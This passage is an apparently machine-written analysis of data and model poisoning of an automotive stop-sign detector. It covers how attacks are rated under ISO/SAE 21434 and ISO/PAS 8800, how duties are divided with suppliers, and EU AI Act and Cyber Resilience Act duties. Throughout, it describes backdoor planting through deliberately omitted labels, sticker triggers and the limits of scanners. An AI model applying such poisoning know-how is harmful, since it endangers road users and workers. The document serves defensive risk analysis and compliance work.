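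Hardware attacks on cars have the same problem. Breier and Hou show that one attack, which disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, can score from 11 to 27 points and receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether the attacker is the first to try it or copies a published method, and on how much access they have. They propose treating a low rating as a claim that needs evidence. Until that evidence exists, engineers would rate the attack as if the attacker were copying a known method and the component had no special resistance.

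Breier and Hou designed this rule for attacks on finished hardware and exclude supply-chain tampering from their method, but the rule suits labels well. A carmaker would rate the attack path through a labelling firm's employee as high until it saw proof, such as the firm's audit trail, that one person cannot change hundreds of boxes unnoticed.

### Where the method strains

A backdoor attack requires access to the pipeline once, before production, to plant the backdoor. Somebody can then trigger it, perhaps years later, by putting a sticker on a sign. The points for planting the backdoor are a poor guide to how hard it is to trigger. After the trigger becomes known, a layman with a yellow sticker can use it in minutes, which scores 0 or close to it. Breier and Hou note that smart card certifiers rate finding an attack and repeating it separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. An employee can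 plant a backdoor only until training ends, so a better poisoning method published next year threatens the next detector but not the cars already sold.

The two simpler rating methods work even less well for poisoning. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, so a network attack rates high and a physical one very low. The employee works over a network and the sticker is physical, so the rating depends on which part the analyst considers predominant. The other method uses a formula from the CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. Physical attacks score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

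The number of affected cars also hardly changes the rating. One fatal crash already makes the impact severe, so a backdoor in a million cars is rated the same. Breier and Hou therefore ask separately whether an attacker who succeeds against one unit also gains power over others. If so, and the impact is major or severe, they require test results, not just documents from the supplier. For the detector, this would mean a test like the one with 29 planted backdoors.

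Laboratory measurements can make an attack look easier than it is. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort needed to poison a classifier of German road signs. The attack took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, which would score 0 for elapsed time under ISO/SAE 21434. But the researchers poisoned half the training data, which they already had, so the measurement leaves out the hard part, getting access to the data. They used a general standard for measuring information security, not ISO/SAE 21434, and concluded that computing time, hardware and the number of steps do not combine into one value for effort.

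*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack that feeds false sensor readings into a car's network. Earlier attacks of this kind required a model of how the vehicle behaves, but this one learns the behavior from recorded measurements, which raises the feasibility from low to high. The new attack and four conventional ones all get a risk value of 5, although some are far easier to catch with intrusion detectors than others.

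The paper proposes a second risk figure that accounts for the measured detection rate. For a backdoor, that rate would have to come from tests with planted backdoors, which do not cover an attacker who knows the scanner.

Breier and Hou's method also makes precise the fourth view's best argument, that a saboteur could simply cover the sign. In their method, one attack path dominates another if it is at least as easy on all five factors and can cause all the same damage. Engineers can then set the dominated path aside if no control could remove the dominant one. Covering a sign scores close to 0, so it dominates the poisoning path if the damage scenario is "a car fails to stop at a junction", but not if it is "every car of one model ignores marked signs that human drivers can see". Whether the fourth view holds therefore depends on how the damage scenario is worded, and a carmaker that sells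 a million cars with the same detector should include the second wording.

### Tailored methods

The methods published in 2025 and 2026 mostly help analysts find attack paths inside the vehicle. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to build attack trees from a description of a system's components. In four industry projects, it found 11 critical attack paths, which penetration testers confirmed and the companies fixed. If the description omits the labelling firm, the attack trees will probably omit it too. Penetration testers could also check the label path by using an annotator's account to leave out a few bounding boxes, seeing whether anyone notices, and restoring the boxes before training.

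*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. STRIDE classes removing a box as tampering, so an analyst who checks every asset in the pipeline against it should at least come across this threat. For cameras, *SoK* (2024) applies the standard's impact and feasibility ratings to published attacks on the image processing of autonomous vehicles, and includes an online tool for rating new ones. Both papers make the analysis more systematic, but neither provides the missing evidence on how long it takes to poison a real carmaker's data.

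### Handing the result to the safety team

Safety engineers working under ISO 26262 do not analyse malicious causes, so they depend on the cybersecurity team to do so. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between the two disciplines. It lists threat scenarios and hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals, and conflicting requirements as examples of what they might exchange.

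For the detector, the safety team would first look for a hazard that matches the damage scenario, such as "the car does not stop at a stop sign". If the team's list has none, the hazard analysis is incomplete even if no one ever attacks the car. The team would then check which of its own assumptions the attack breaks. For example, SR1, the 95% detection requirement, is adequate only if the misses are scattered.

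The safety team should not convert the risk value into an ASIL, which assumes ordinary traffic. It needs to know what the detector will do if the attack succeeds, and what the cybersecurity team has assumed. Suppose the labelling firm introduces two-person approval, and the carmaker checks that it works. The employee's window of opportunity becomes difficult, which raises the sum from 11 to 20, and the risk value falls from 5 to 3. The cybersecurity claim might then read:

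> The remaining risk from altered labels has a risk value of 3, and we retain it. We assume nobody at the labelling firm can omit or remove a stop-sign box without a second person's approval. If this assumption is wrong, the detector may miss a marked sign in every frame.

The last sentence is the most useful to safety engineers because they can test it without knowing the trigger. They delete every stop-sign detection from a recorded drive and check whether the map channel still stops the car.

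Some security measures create new hazards. If the car's software does not load a detector whose signature fails to match, a corrupted file leaves the car without sign recognition, perhaps after a restart mid-journey. The cybersecurity team would prefer to block the file, but the safety team has to decide what the car does next, for example whether it hands control back to the driver or keeps automated driving switched off.

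## Who is responsible under ISO/PAS 8800 and supplier agreements

The cybersecurity team's claim about the detector assumes that nobody at the labelling firm can omit or remove a stop-sign box without a second person's approval. The carmaker may have no contract with that firm, because the perception supplier (the Tier-1 that builds the detector) usually hires the annotators. In that case, the carmaker has to get the supplier to require two-person approval from the labelling firm. ISO/PAS 8800 describes the work that data need, but none of its 15 clauses and eight annexes is about dividing that work among companies. The car industry uses two contract documents to divide it, one from ISO 26262 and one from ISO/SAE 21434.

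### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires for data

Clause 7, on managing AI safety, contains a reference life cycle for the AI system and allows for repeated training and testing. Clause 11 covers data. According to Hawkins, developers must define a life cycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. They must look for shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement, find the root causes, and write dataset requirements that prevent or limit them. They must also be able to trace these requirements to safety requirements such as SR1.

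These rules apply to the datasets that developers use for the AI system, but it is unclear whether those include the data used to train a purchased backbone. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the rules cover both supervised and unsupervised learning, so a backbone's training method would not exempt it. But a supplier cannot analyse data it has never seen, and Hawkins applies the life cycle only to the developers' own images.

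ISO/PAS 8800 devotes about six pages to dataset safety analysis (clause 11.4.3), more than to any other stage of the dataset life cycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2025) explains how to do this analysis. Developers start from nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They then apply ordinary safety methods while they specify, design and build the dataset.

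One of these methods, the hazard and operability study, uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the stop-sign labels, "no" might suggest "no box around a visible stop sign", and the analysts then look for causes. If they write "an annotator overlooks the sign", they will probably choose training and random checks, as in Hawkins's example. Writing "an annotator leaves out the box on purpose" gives them a reason to pay for independent double labelling, because a second, honest annotator who misses 2% of signs would let through only about one of the 50 deliberate omissions (50 × 0.02). The method works for both causes, but somebody has to suggest the second one. The examples Abbaspour and colleagues give are accidental, such as missing night-time pedestrians and labelling errors.

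Simple checks of the finished dataset can miss sabotage too. In one test case, a dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations. But an image would count as annotated even if the annotator had boxed a speed-limit sign and skipped the stop sign next to it.

Clause 15 extends the question of confidence in tools to AI. It covers development frameworks (the software libraries engineers use to build and train networks), other tools, and principles for training and evaluating models on data. For the stop-sign detector, this should include the labelling tool and the training code. Ordinary validation would probably not reveal tampering with either, as with an automatic labeller.

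### Accidents or attacks

ISO/PAS 8800 is about accidental faults. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and ISO describes the safety analysis as focused on insufficiencies. None of the clause headings mentions security or tampering, and the five related publications on AI safety that ISO lists in the introduction do not include ISO/SAE 21434. A note within a clause may mention attacks, but a company could probably meet the requirements that Hawkins summarises without considering attacks.

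Some of the missing material may be in ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving systems. ISO describes Annex B of the specification as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's working title in March 2023 as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". Even if the final annex covers poisoning well, it would not apply to a driver-assistance system that only displays signs or warns the driver, because it is written for automated driving.

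Poisoned data are relevant to ISO/PAS 8800 because 50 missing bounding boxes can violate SR1 for signs with yellow squares, whether or not the annotator omitted them deliberately. A safety engineer can therefore list sabotage as a root cause under the current edition.

The December 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still current, and the planned successor series is at an early stage. A supply contract signed now should name the 2024 edition and settle who pays for any extra work the new series requires.

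### The two interface agreements

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers distributed development, in which a customer and its suppliers share the safety work. The customer checks that a supplier is capable of the work, and has to ask for compliance with the standard in its request for quotation. Once it has chosen a supplier, the two companies write a **development interface agreement**. They name a safety manager on each side, decide which safety activities each company carries out, list the documents they will exchange, and agree on compatible tools and processes. During the project, the supplier has to report problems that could affect safety.

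ISO/SAE 21434 has an equivalent for security, the **cybersecurity interface agreement**. In it, the companies name contact people, divide the activities, decide what information to share, and set milestones. They also define when security support for the component ends. For a detector, this should settle how long the supplier remains responsible for retraining it if somebody finds a backdoor. The standard recommends signing the agreement before the shared work starts and using a responsibility table. Its example template marks each company's part in an activity with R for responsible, A for approval, S for support, I for inform, or C for consult.

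The two agreements can leave a gap when different departments write them. Suppose the safety agreement makes the labelling firm's quality team responsible for accurate boxes, and the cybersecurity agreement makes its IT staff responsible for protecting the files. A reviewer who finds 50 missing boxes would report a quality defect, the quality team would redraw them, and nobody would investigate the account used to submit the incomplete labels. The companies can avoid this by using one table of responsibilities for both agreements, or at least a shared route for reporting unexplained changes to labels.

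Timing is harder to fix because both standards assume that the companies agree before the work starts, while a perception supplier often reuses data and weights from older projects. The annotators may have finished years before the carmaker signs, and nobody can create an access log for them afterwards. The agreement should therefore list the inherited data separately, with any existing records for each batch, and state whether the supplier will relabel the batches without records.

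### A division of work for the stop-sign detector

In this example, the carmaker has a contract with the perception supplier, and the supplier has a contract with the labelling contractor. The supplier has downloaded an open-weight backbone (a model whose weights anyone can obtain) instead of using the truck model.

| Task | Who does it | Who approves it | Who keeps the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
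| Hashing | The contractor hashes each image together with its boxes. The supplier hashes the weights after download, fine-tuning and compression. | The supplier recomputes the contractor's hashes. The carmaker compares the last hash with the file in the car. | The carmaker keeps the digests and the supplier keeps the files. |
| Access logs | The contractor logs every change to a box under a personal account. The supplier logs changes to training code and checkpoints. | The supplier reviews the contractor's log. The carmaker spot-checks both. | Each company keeps its own log and sends its customer a daily copy. |
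| Screening | The supplier scans the backbone and the compressed detector. | A carmaker team that has planted test backdoors in copies of the detector | The carmaker keeps the results of every run, including failed ones. |
| Incident notice | Whichever company finds a problem tells the other two within one working day. | The carmaker decides whether to stop a release or restrict cars on the road. | The carmaker keeps the incident file. The others preserve their data and logs unchanged. |
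| Retraining | The contractor relabels suspect frames with different staff. The supplier retrains and tests. | The carmaker releases the new detector. | The supplier keeps both datasets and all checkpoints. The carmaker keeps the digests and test results. |

The company that does the work never holds the only copy of the evidence. If an administrator at the labelling contractor deletes a log entry, it remains in the supplier's copy from the previous day. The copies also survive if the contractor goes out of business while the cars are still on the road.

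Storage is a minor obstacle at this scale. If the 52,000 images were full-HD frames, they would take up about 320 gigabytes uncompressed. The Swedish interviews suggest that confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. The carmaker could accept digests for its own files and read the logs at the supplier's premises, but it would then depend on the supplier to preserve the logs.

The incident row requires direct notice because ordinary contracts pass news along one step at a time. If each contract allows three working days, the carmaker could learn of a stolen annotator's password six working days after the contractor did. The contractor has no agreement with the carmaker, so the supplier has to write the duty into its own contract. The wording might be:

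> The contractor tells the supplier and the carmaker within one working day of finding a label change it cannot explain or an account that somebody else has used. It names the affected frames and deletes nothing until the carmaker agrees in writing.

The carmaker can delegate all these tasks, but the approval authority will still question the carmaker, because UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to verify information from their supply chains. EU law also places some duties directly on suppliers.

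### The publisher that signs nothing

The backbone's publisher does not appear in the table because it has not agreed to do anything. Open-weight licences typically offer the model without a warranty, and the publisher may not know who has downloaded it. The perception supplier, as the integrator, takes on the publisher's share of the work but can do only part of it.

| Task | What a publisher under contract could provide | What the supplier can do alone |
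|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Signed digests of the weights and the pretraining data | Hash the download, and check it against the publisher's signature if there is one |
| Access logs | A record of who changed the data, code and weights | Nothing |
| Screening | A scan by staff who know the training data | A scan of the weights with its own clean images |
| Incident notice | A direct warning to every customer | Watch the publisher's announcements and the security news |
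| Retraining | A corrected model | Try to remove the backdoor, or start again from another backbone |

The access log is the one missing item that the supplier cannot replace, because the events it would record happened inside another organisation. This could be a reason to choose a commercial backbone whose publisher accepts audits, even if an open one scores slightly better on ordinary tests.

The remaining tasks are feasible but easy to overlook. If the interface agreement covers only work on "the supplier's deliverables", the supplier may argue that it didn't make the backbone, while the carmaker assumes that the supplier has checked it. The agreement should name the backbone and its version, and assign the publisher's tasks to whichever company chose it. A carmaker that insisted on a particular backbone so that it could use the same one in several systems should screen it and watch for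 warnings itself. Someone should also keep a second backbone ready, since replacing the first after an incident means repeating the fine-tuning, compression and testing.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components they depend on. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, companies can search their lists to see which products contain that library. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

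The fullest official description of such a bill of materials is from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries work with the European Commission. In May 2026 the group published minimum elements in seven categories: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For the stop-sign detector, the bill would name the perception supplier and the backbone's publisher as producers, list the backbone as the model's predecessor, and include a hash of the weights. The dataset entries would give the source of the images, the labelling steps and software, and the method that generated the artificial rain.

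The predecessor entry would let a carmaker with two camera channels compare the two suppliers' bills and discover that both had fine-tuned the same public backbone. If the backbone were reported to contain a backdoor, the carmaker could also find every affected car model in minutes instead of writing to all its suppliers.

These benefits depend on honest and complete entries. A supplier can leave the labelling firm's subcontractors out of the bill by mistake, and a signature on the bill shows only who wrote it. The G7 group defines the dataset hash as one "over the dataset file", so companies that store boxes in separate files should agree to hash those as well. The elements are voluntary, and the group warns that a bill is not enough by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools work well for ordinary software because researchers publish lists of known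 flaws, but there is no equally established list of poisoned datasets. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency, expects the elements to change as the technology develops.

General software rules are not enough for a learned component. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations. It lets companies leave out files that contain no code, so a supplier could follow it and still omit the labels, and arguably the weights. It adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 elements.

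But two of its general rules are useful here. Suppliers should state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it, which shows a carmaker where it can still negotiate. They should also issue a new bill for each version, so a detector compressed for three types of chip needs three hashes.

CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. CycloneDX has been able to describe models and datasets since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024. The SPDX version that ISO adopted as an international standard in 2021 lacks fields for either. If a contract asks only for "an SPDX file", the supplier could therefore deliver a bill of materials with no place for the training data, so the contract should specify the version as well as the G7 elements.

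### Government guidance for buyers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined it. The guidance is not binding and is meant for all kinds of organisations, not just carmakers. Its advice on contracts resembles the sample division of work. Buyers should put security requirements and shared responsibilities in their contracts, obtain audit rights, require an AI bill of materials, and ensure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

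It also contains questions for suppliers, such as "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" If a perception supplier answers "we check the hashes," that is only a partial answer, and the carmaker should then ask who could change the labels before the contractor hashed them.

The centre's advice to use pruning, compression and fine-tuning to reduce some poisoning attacks is optimistic, because backdoors often survived such treatment in the experiments on robots and image models. Its recommendation to keep a register of tested and approved model versions is more dependable. If the training software loads backbones only from the register, an engineer cannot swap in a newer download without anyone noticing.

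The centre also states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that surveys have found affected organisations. This is weak evidence against the fourth view, because the guidance does not name the victims or describe what happened to them. A carmaker cannot tell whether any case involved a labelling contractor, a public dataset or a chatbot that learned from its users.

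## What EU law requires against data and model poisoning

Interface agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and a labelling firm or a backbone's publisher may refuse to sign. Two EU laws could give the buyer more leverage. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and explicitly covers data and model poisoning. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers the cybersecurity of connected products. As of December 2026, makers do not yet have to comply with most of either law, and neither applies directly to the stop-sign detector.

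### Article 15 and "where appropriate"

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, if an independent body must assess that product. They also include AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. *Article 15*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the act, summarises this as a duty to tailor the solutions to the system's risks and context.

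The five verbs are compatible with every view of the problem. Two-person approval of labels prevents poisoning, a scan may detect it, and a second sensor channel controls the damage. A supporter of the fourth view could argue that elaborate measures are not "appropriate" because an attack is so unlikely.

On a narrow reading, "where appropriate" excuses a maker only from addressing threats that cannot arise, such as model poisoning in a system that has no bought components. On a broad reading, it also excuses measures that cost too much for the risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads an element of proportionality into the paragraph, which supports the broad reading. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for when a measure is appropriate, but these have no legal force. The act does not set a required detection rate or a number of poisoned images that a system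 must withstand, so each maker has to decide what is enough and defend that decision later.

The words "unauthorised third parties" cause another difficulty because some attackers are not outsiders in the usual sense. An annotator who deliberately leaves out boxes has an account and a contract, and a publisher who plants a backdoor is altering its own model. But the list of attacks in the same paragraph does not depend on who carries them out, so a maker would be unwise to leave suppliers and staff out of its analysis.

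Article 15 also requires robustness against unintentional errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine makes its images look different. A maker therefore has to address a detector's weakness to certain stickers even if nobody planted that weakness.

### Data records and supplier agreements

Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. Makers must manage where the data come from and how they collect, label and clean them. The data must be as free of errors as possible. A missing box is an error, so the article indirectly covers the yellow-square attack, but it doesn't cover the red advertising boards, which are labelled correctly. The article doesn't require signatures or hashes, so a maker might describe the origin of its images by naming the labelling firm.

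The article is less clear about whether it covers the pretraining data of bought models. If it did, nobody could lawfully build a high-risk system on a pretrained model whose publisher keeps that data secret. Authorities will therefore probably apply the article mainly to the system maker's own data, which leaves the same gap as in ISO/PAS 8800.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the act. Labelling is a service, so a maker could use this article to ask for the annotators' access log. Suppliers who treat such details as intellectual property would find it harder to refuse.

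*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added AI models to this list by name. It also introduced fines for breaking the rule, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. The fines apply to "providers and operators", and the act defines operators as makers, importers, distributors and users of AI systems. A labelling firm that refuses to sign may therefore escape a fine that its customer has to pay.

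The duty does not apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A vision backbone that only turns pictures into features would normally not qualify, so its publisher would not have this duty to the integrator. An open language model in a machine's voice interface probably would qualify, so its publisher would not be exempt. Some licences described as "open" restrict how people may use the model, and those may not count as free and open-source.

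### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose essential requirements are in Annex I, applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks and, where applicable, protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. This covers a detector's weights, because they are stored in the product. Checking their signature at start-up would be an obvious way to comply, but it would not protect against a backdoor inserted before signing. The training images are not part of the product, and the essential requirements do not mention them.

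A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, partly fills this gap. Under it, the risk assessment for high-risk AI systems should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning", from planning to maintenance. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties by themselves.

Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence on components from third parties, including free ones. Another recital lists four actions and expects a manufacturer to consider one or more of them:

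| Suggested action | What it reveals about a bought backbone |
|---|---|
| Check for the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU product law | Little, since the publisher need not know about a backdoor |
| Check the history of security updates | Whether the publisher responds to reported problems |
| Search public databases of vulnerabilities | Known flaws in the accompanying software, but rarely poisoned weights |
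| Carry out additional security tests | Some backdoors, if the tests include a scan |

A manufacturer could thus do everything the recital suggests without examining the weights. It might even argue that the weights are not a component, because the act defines a component as hardware or software, and software as something that "consists of computer code", whereas a weights file may contain only numbers. This argument would probably fail, because the model cannot run without its weights, but no court has ruled on it.

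Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A backdoor that a manufacturer finds in its own scan does not count as actively exploited without reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. A break-in at the labelling firm could count as a severe incident if the intruder altered the labels behind a product on sale. The 24 hours include weekends, so a manufacturer that receives its supplier's notice on a Friday evening cannot wait until Monday.

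Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately (Prighter, *Chapter 1*).

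This shortcut could let poisoning go undetected. A company might protect its weights file well, deliver updates promptly, and declare Article 15 satisfied without checking its training labels. The recital on data poisoning is the main argument against this, and an inspector could cite it to request the part of the risk assessment that covers training.

### Dates in force in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
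|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses on the act's list |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components of regulated products |

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set the two AI Act dates. Makers would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for safety components.

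A maker that has sold at least one unit of a product model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A medical scanner first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market for years with undocumented training data. If its maker later found a backdoor and replaced the backbone, the change might count as significant and trigger all the duties at once. That risk gives the maker a reason to patch a poisoned model instead of replacing it.

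### Products outside the two laws

Both laws make exceptions for products that have their own safety legislation.

| Product | AI Act Articles 10, 15 and 25 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign detector in a type-approved car | Not directly | Excluded |
| Certified aircraft equipment | Not directly | Excluded |
| Medical device | From August 2028, if high-risk | Excluded |
| Safety component of a lift | From August 2028, if high-risk | Applies if it has a data connection |
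| Safety component of an industrial machine | Through machinery law | Applies if it has a data connection |

For cars and aircraft, only the AI Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final articles apply. These require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components for those sectors. The EU expects the sector laws to include similar requirements "in due course" but sets no deadline for vehicles.

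The vehicle exclusion in the Cyber Resilience Act also covers parts designed for cars, such as a Tier-1 supplier's camera unit. The automotive industry, for which ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800, therefore works mostly under other rules, above all vehicle type approval and UN Regulation No. 155. A general vision backbone sold to many industries is not designed for cars, so its seller might still have to comply with the Act.

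Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to many medical devices, but their makers cannot use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act to show that they meet its cybersecurity requirements, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, have drafted one on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to BSI, the draft stems from a request by the Commission. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, makers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

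The draft has not reached that stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the draft as not harmonised and gives 7 May 2026 as the start of its formal enquiry. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the national standards body. According to its own text, the draft is subject to change and may not be referred to as a European Standard.

The draft treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately, with a subclause for each of the five verbs in Article 15. It has clauses on "poisoning resistance testing", acceptance criteria and documentation, so a company that bought a backbone and never tested it would struggle to claim that it followed the draft.

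The draft does not require makers to scan for backdoors, because it defines detection broadly enough to include monitoring the system's behaviour and analysing its data. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the maker can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft covers the two kinds of poisoning in about four pages, and the clause on poisoning tests shares a page with three other headings, which leaves little room for specific scanning methods or detection rates.

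The draft standard prEN 18282 also covers only threats specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. A maker that follows it alone could therefore overlook the risk of an annotator's password being stolen, one of the most likely ways for an attacker to get into its dataset.

Until the standard is ready, makers can use guidance from national authorities. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The agency sensibly recommends that supplier contracts provide for regular audits, security tests, deadlines for fixing flaws, and incident plans. It also recommends version control for data sources and warns against reusing models from the internet without checking them.

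AESIA's technical advice on poisoning is weaker. It mainly recommends code analysis and penetration tests against backdoors, but code analysis does not examine weights, and the tests it describes are designed to find other kinds of attack. It suggests removing statistical outliers from the training data, but an ordinary street scene with one missing bounding box would hardly stand out. It also recommends STRIP, which may not work when the trigger makes an object disappear.

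AI News reports that European standards organisations have approved ETSI EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI and covers data poisoning. Approval alone does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### A safety camera with a bought backbone

Suppose a company makes a camera unit that stops an industrial robot when a person enters its work area. The company bought a vision backbone from a software vendor and fine-tuned it on 30,000 images labelled by a contractor. If an annotator left out the boxes around workers whose vests carry a yellow square, the unit would miss those workers and the robot would keep moving. The company plans to start selling the unit in September 2028.

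The Omnibus moved machinery to the same part of the AI Act as cars and aircraft, so Articles 10 and 15 no longer apply to it directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim is to regulate AI in machines through the sector's own law. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

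The company first has to establish whether its unit is high-risk, which depends on whether machinery law requires an independent assessment. The law requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers could argue over whether a network with fixed weights evolves, so a cautious company would assume that its unit is covered. If the new machinery requirements follow the AI Act closely, the company's file would contain at least the following.

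| Record | Source of the duty | Contents in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | AI Act, through machinery law | Who filmed and labelled the images, the labelling instructions, the cleaning steps |
| Pretrained model | AI Act, through machinery law | The backbone's name, version and vendor, and what the company changed |
| Measures against poisoning | AI Act, through machinery law | A measure for each of the five verbs, or a reason for leaving it out |
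| Tests | AI Act, through machinery law | Test data, logs, and signed and dated reports |
| Cybersecurity risk assessment | Cyber Resilience Act | Poisoning as a threat, and the checks made on the backbone |
| Bill of materials | Cyber Resilience Act | At least the main software components |
| Safety-critical software and data | Machinery Regulation | The detector's weights, and how the unit protects them from corruption |

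The company should add a digest of the weights, even though the law does not require one. It has to keep the technical file for at least ten years.

To describe its measures against poisoning, the company could write that two annotators label every image independently (prevent) and that it scans the final detector and tests the scanner on planted backdoors (detect). If it finds a backdoor, it stops deliveries and warns customers (respond), then retrains from a second backbone (resolve). A light curtain, which stops the robot when someone interrupts one of its beams, works without the camera (control). The company could reasonably argue that a more expensive scan is not "appropriate" if it has the light curtain, but that argument would be hard to defend without one, because a single missed detection could kill a worker.

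The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the machinery requirements must reflect, and Article 25 is not among them. The company therefore cannot count on a legal right to help from the backbone's vendor. If it wants the vendor's training records or early warning of a compromise, it has to negotiate for them in the purchase contract.

### Criticism and replies

Article 15 lists the attacks but does not specify how much protection is enough, so two makers with the same product could reach opposite conclusions about whether they must scan. The drafters of prEN 18282 explain that techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than others. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also says that the right measures depend on the system and that parts of AI security are still being researched. These are good reasons for the flexible wording, and a law that simply required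 a scan would encourage makers to run the cheapest one and treat a clean result as proof. But makers still have to guess what an inspector will accept. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 25, which could reduce the uncertainty if they include worked examples on poisoning.

The EU's legislators largely accept the criticism about delays. They say they postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, and that enforcing the old dates would have raised costs without justification. The extra time helps only if the standards arrive well before August 2028. Makers of safety components often fix their designs and data years in advance, and a company that starts labelling images in early 2027 has to choose its controls without a finished standard. Keeping detailed labelling logs from the start would be safer.

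Companies also complained that the AI Act overlapped with existing product law. The legislators responded with the change for machinery, the repeated Article 12 rule, and a power for the Commission to limit AI Act duties where sector laws give equal protection. These changes should spare makers some duplicate paperwork. But for machinery, they replace requirements makers could read in the AI Act with ones the Commission still has to write. In the meantime, makers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show they comply with the machinery requirements, but prEN 18282 is not yet a harmonised standard.
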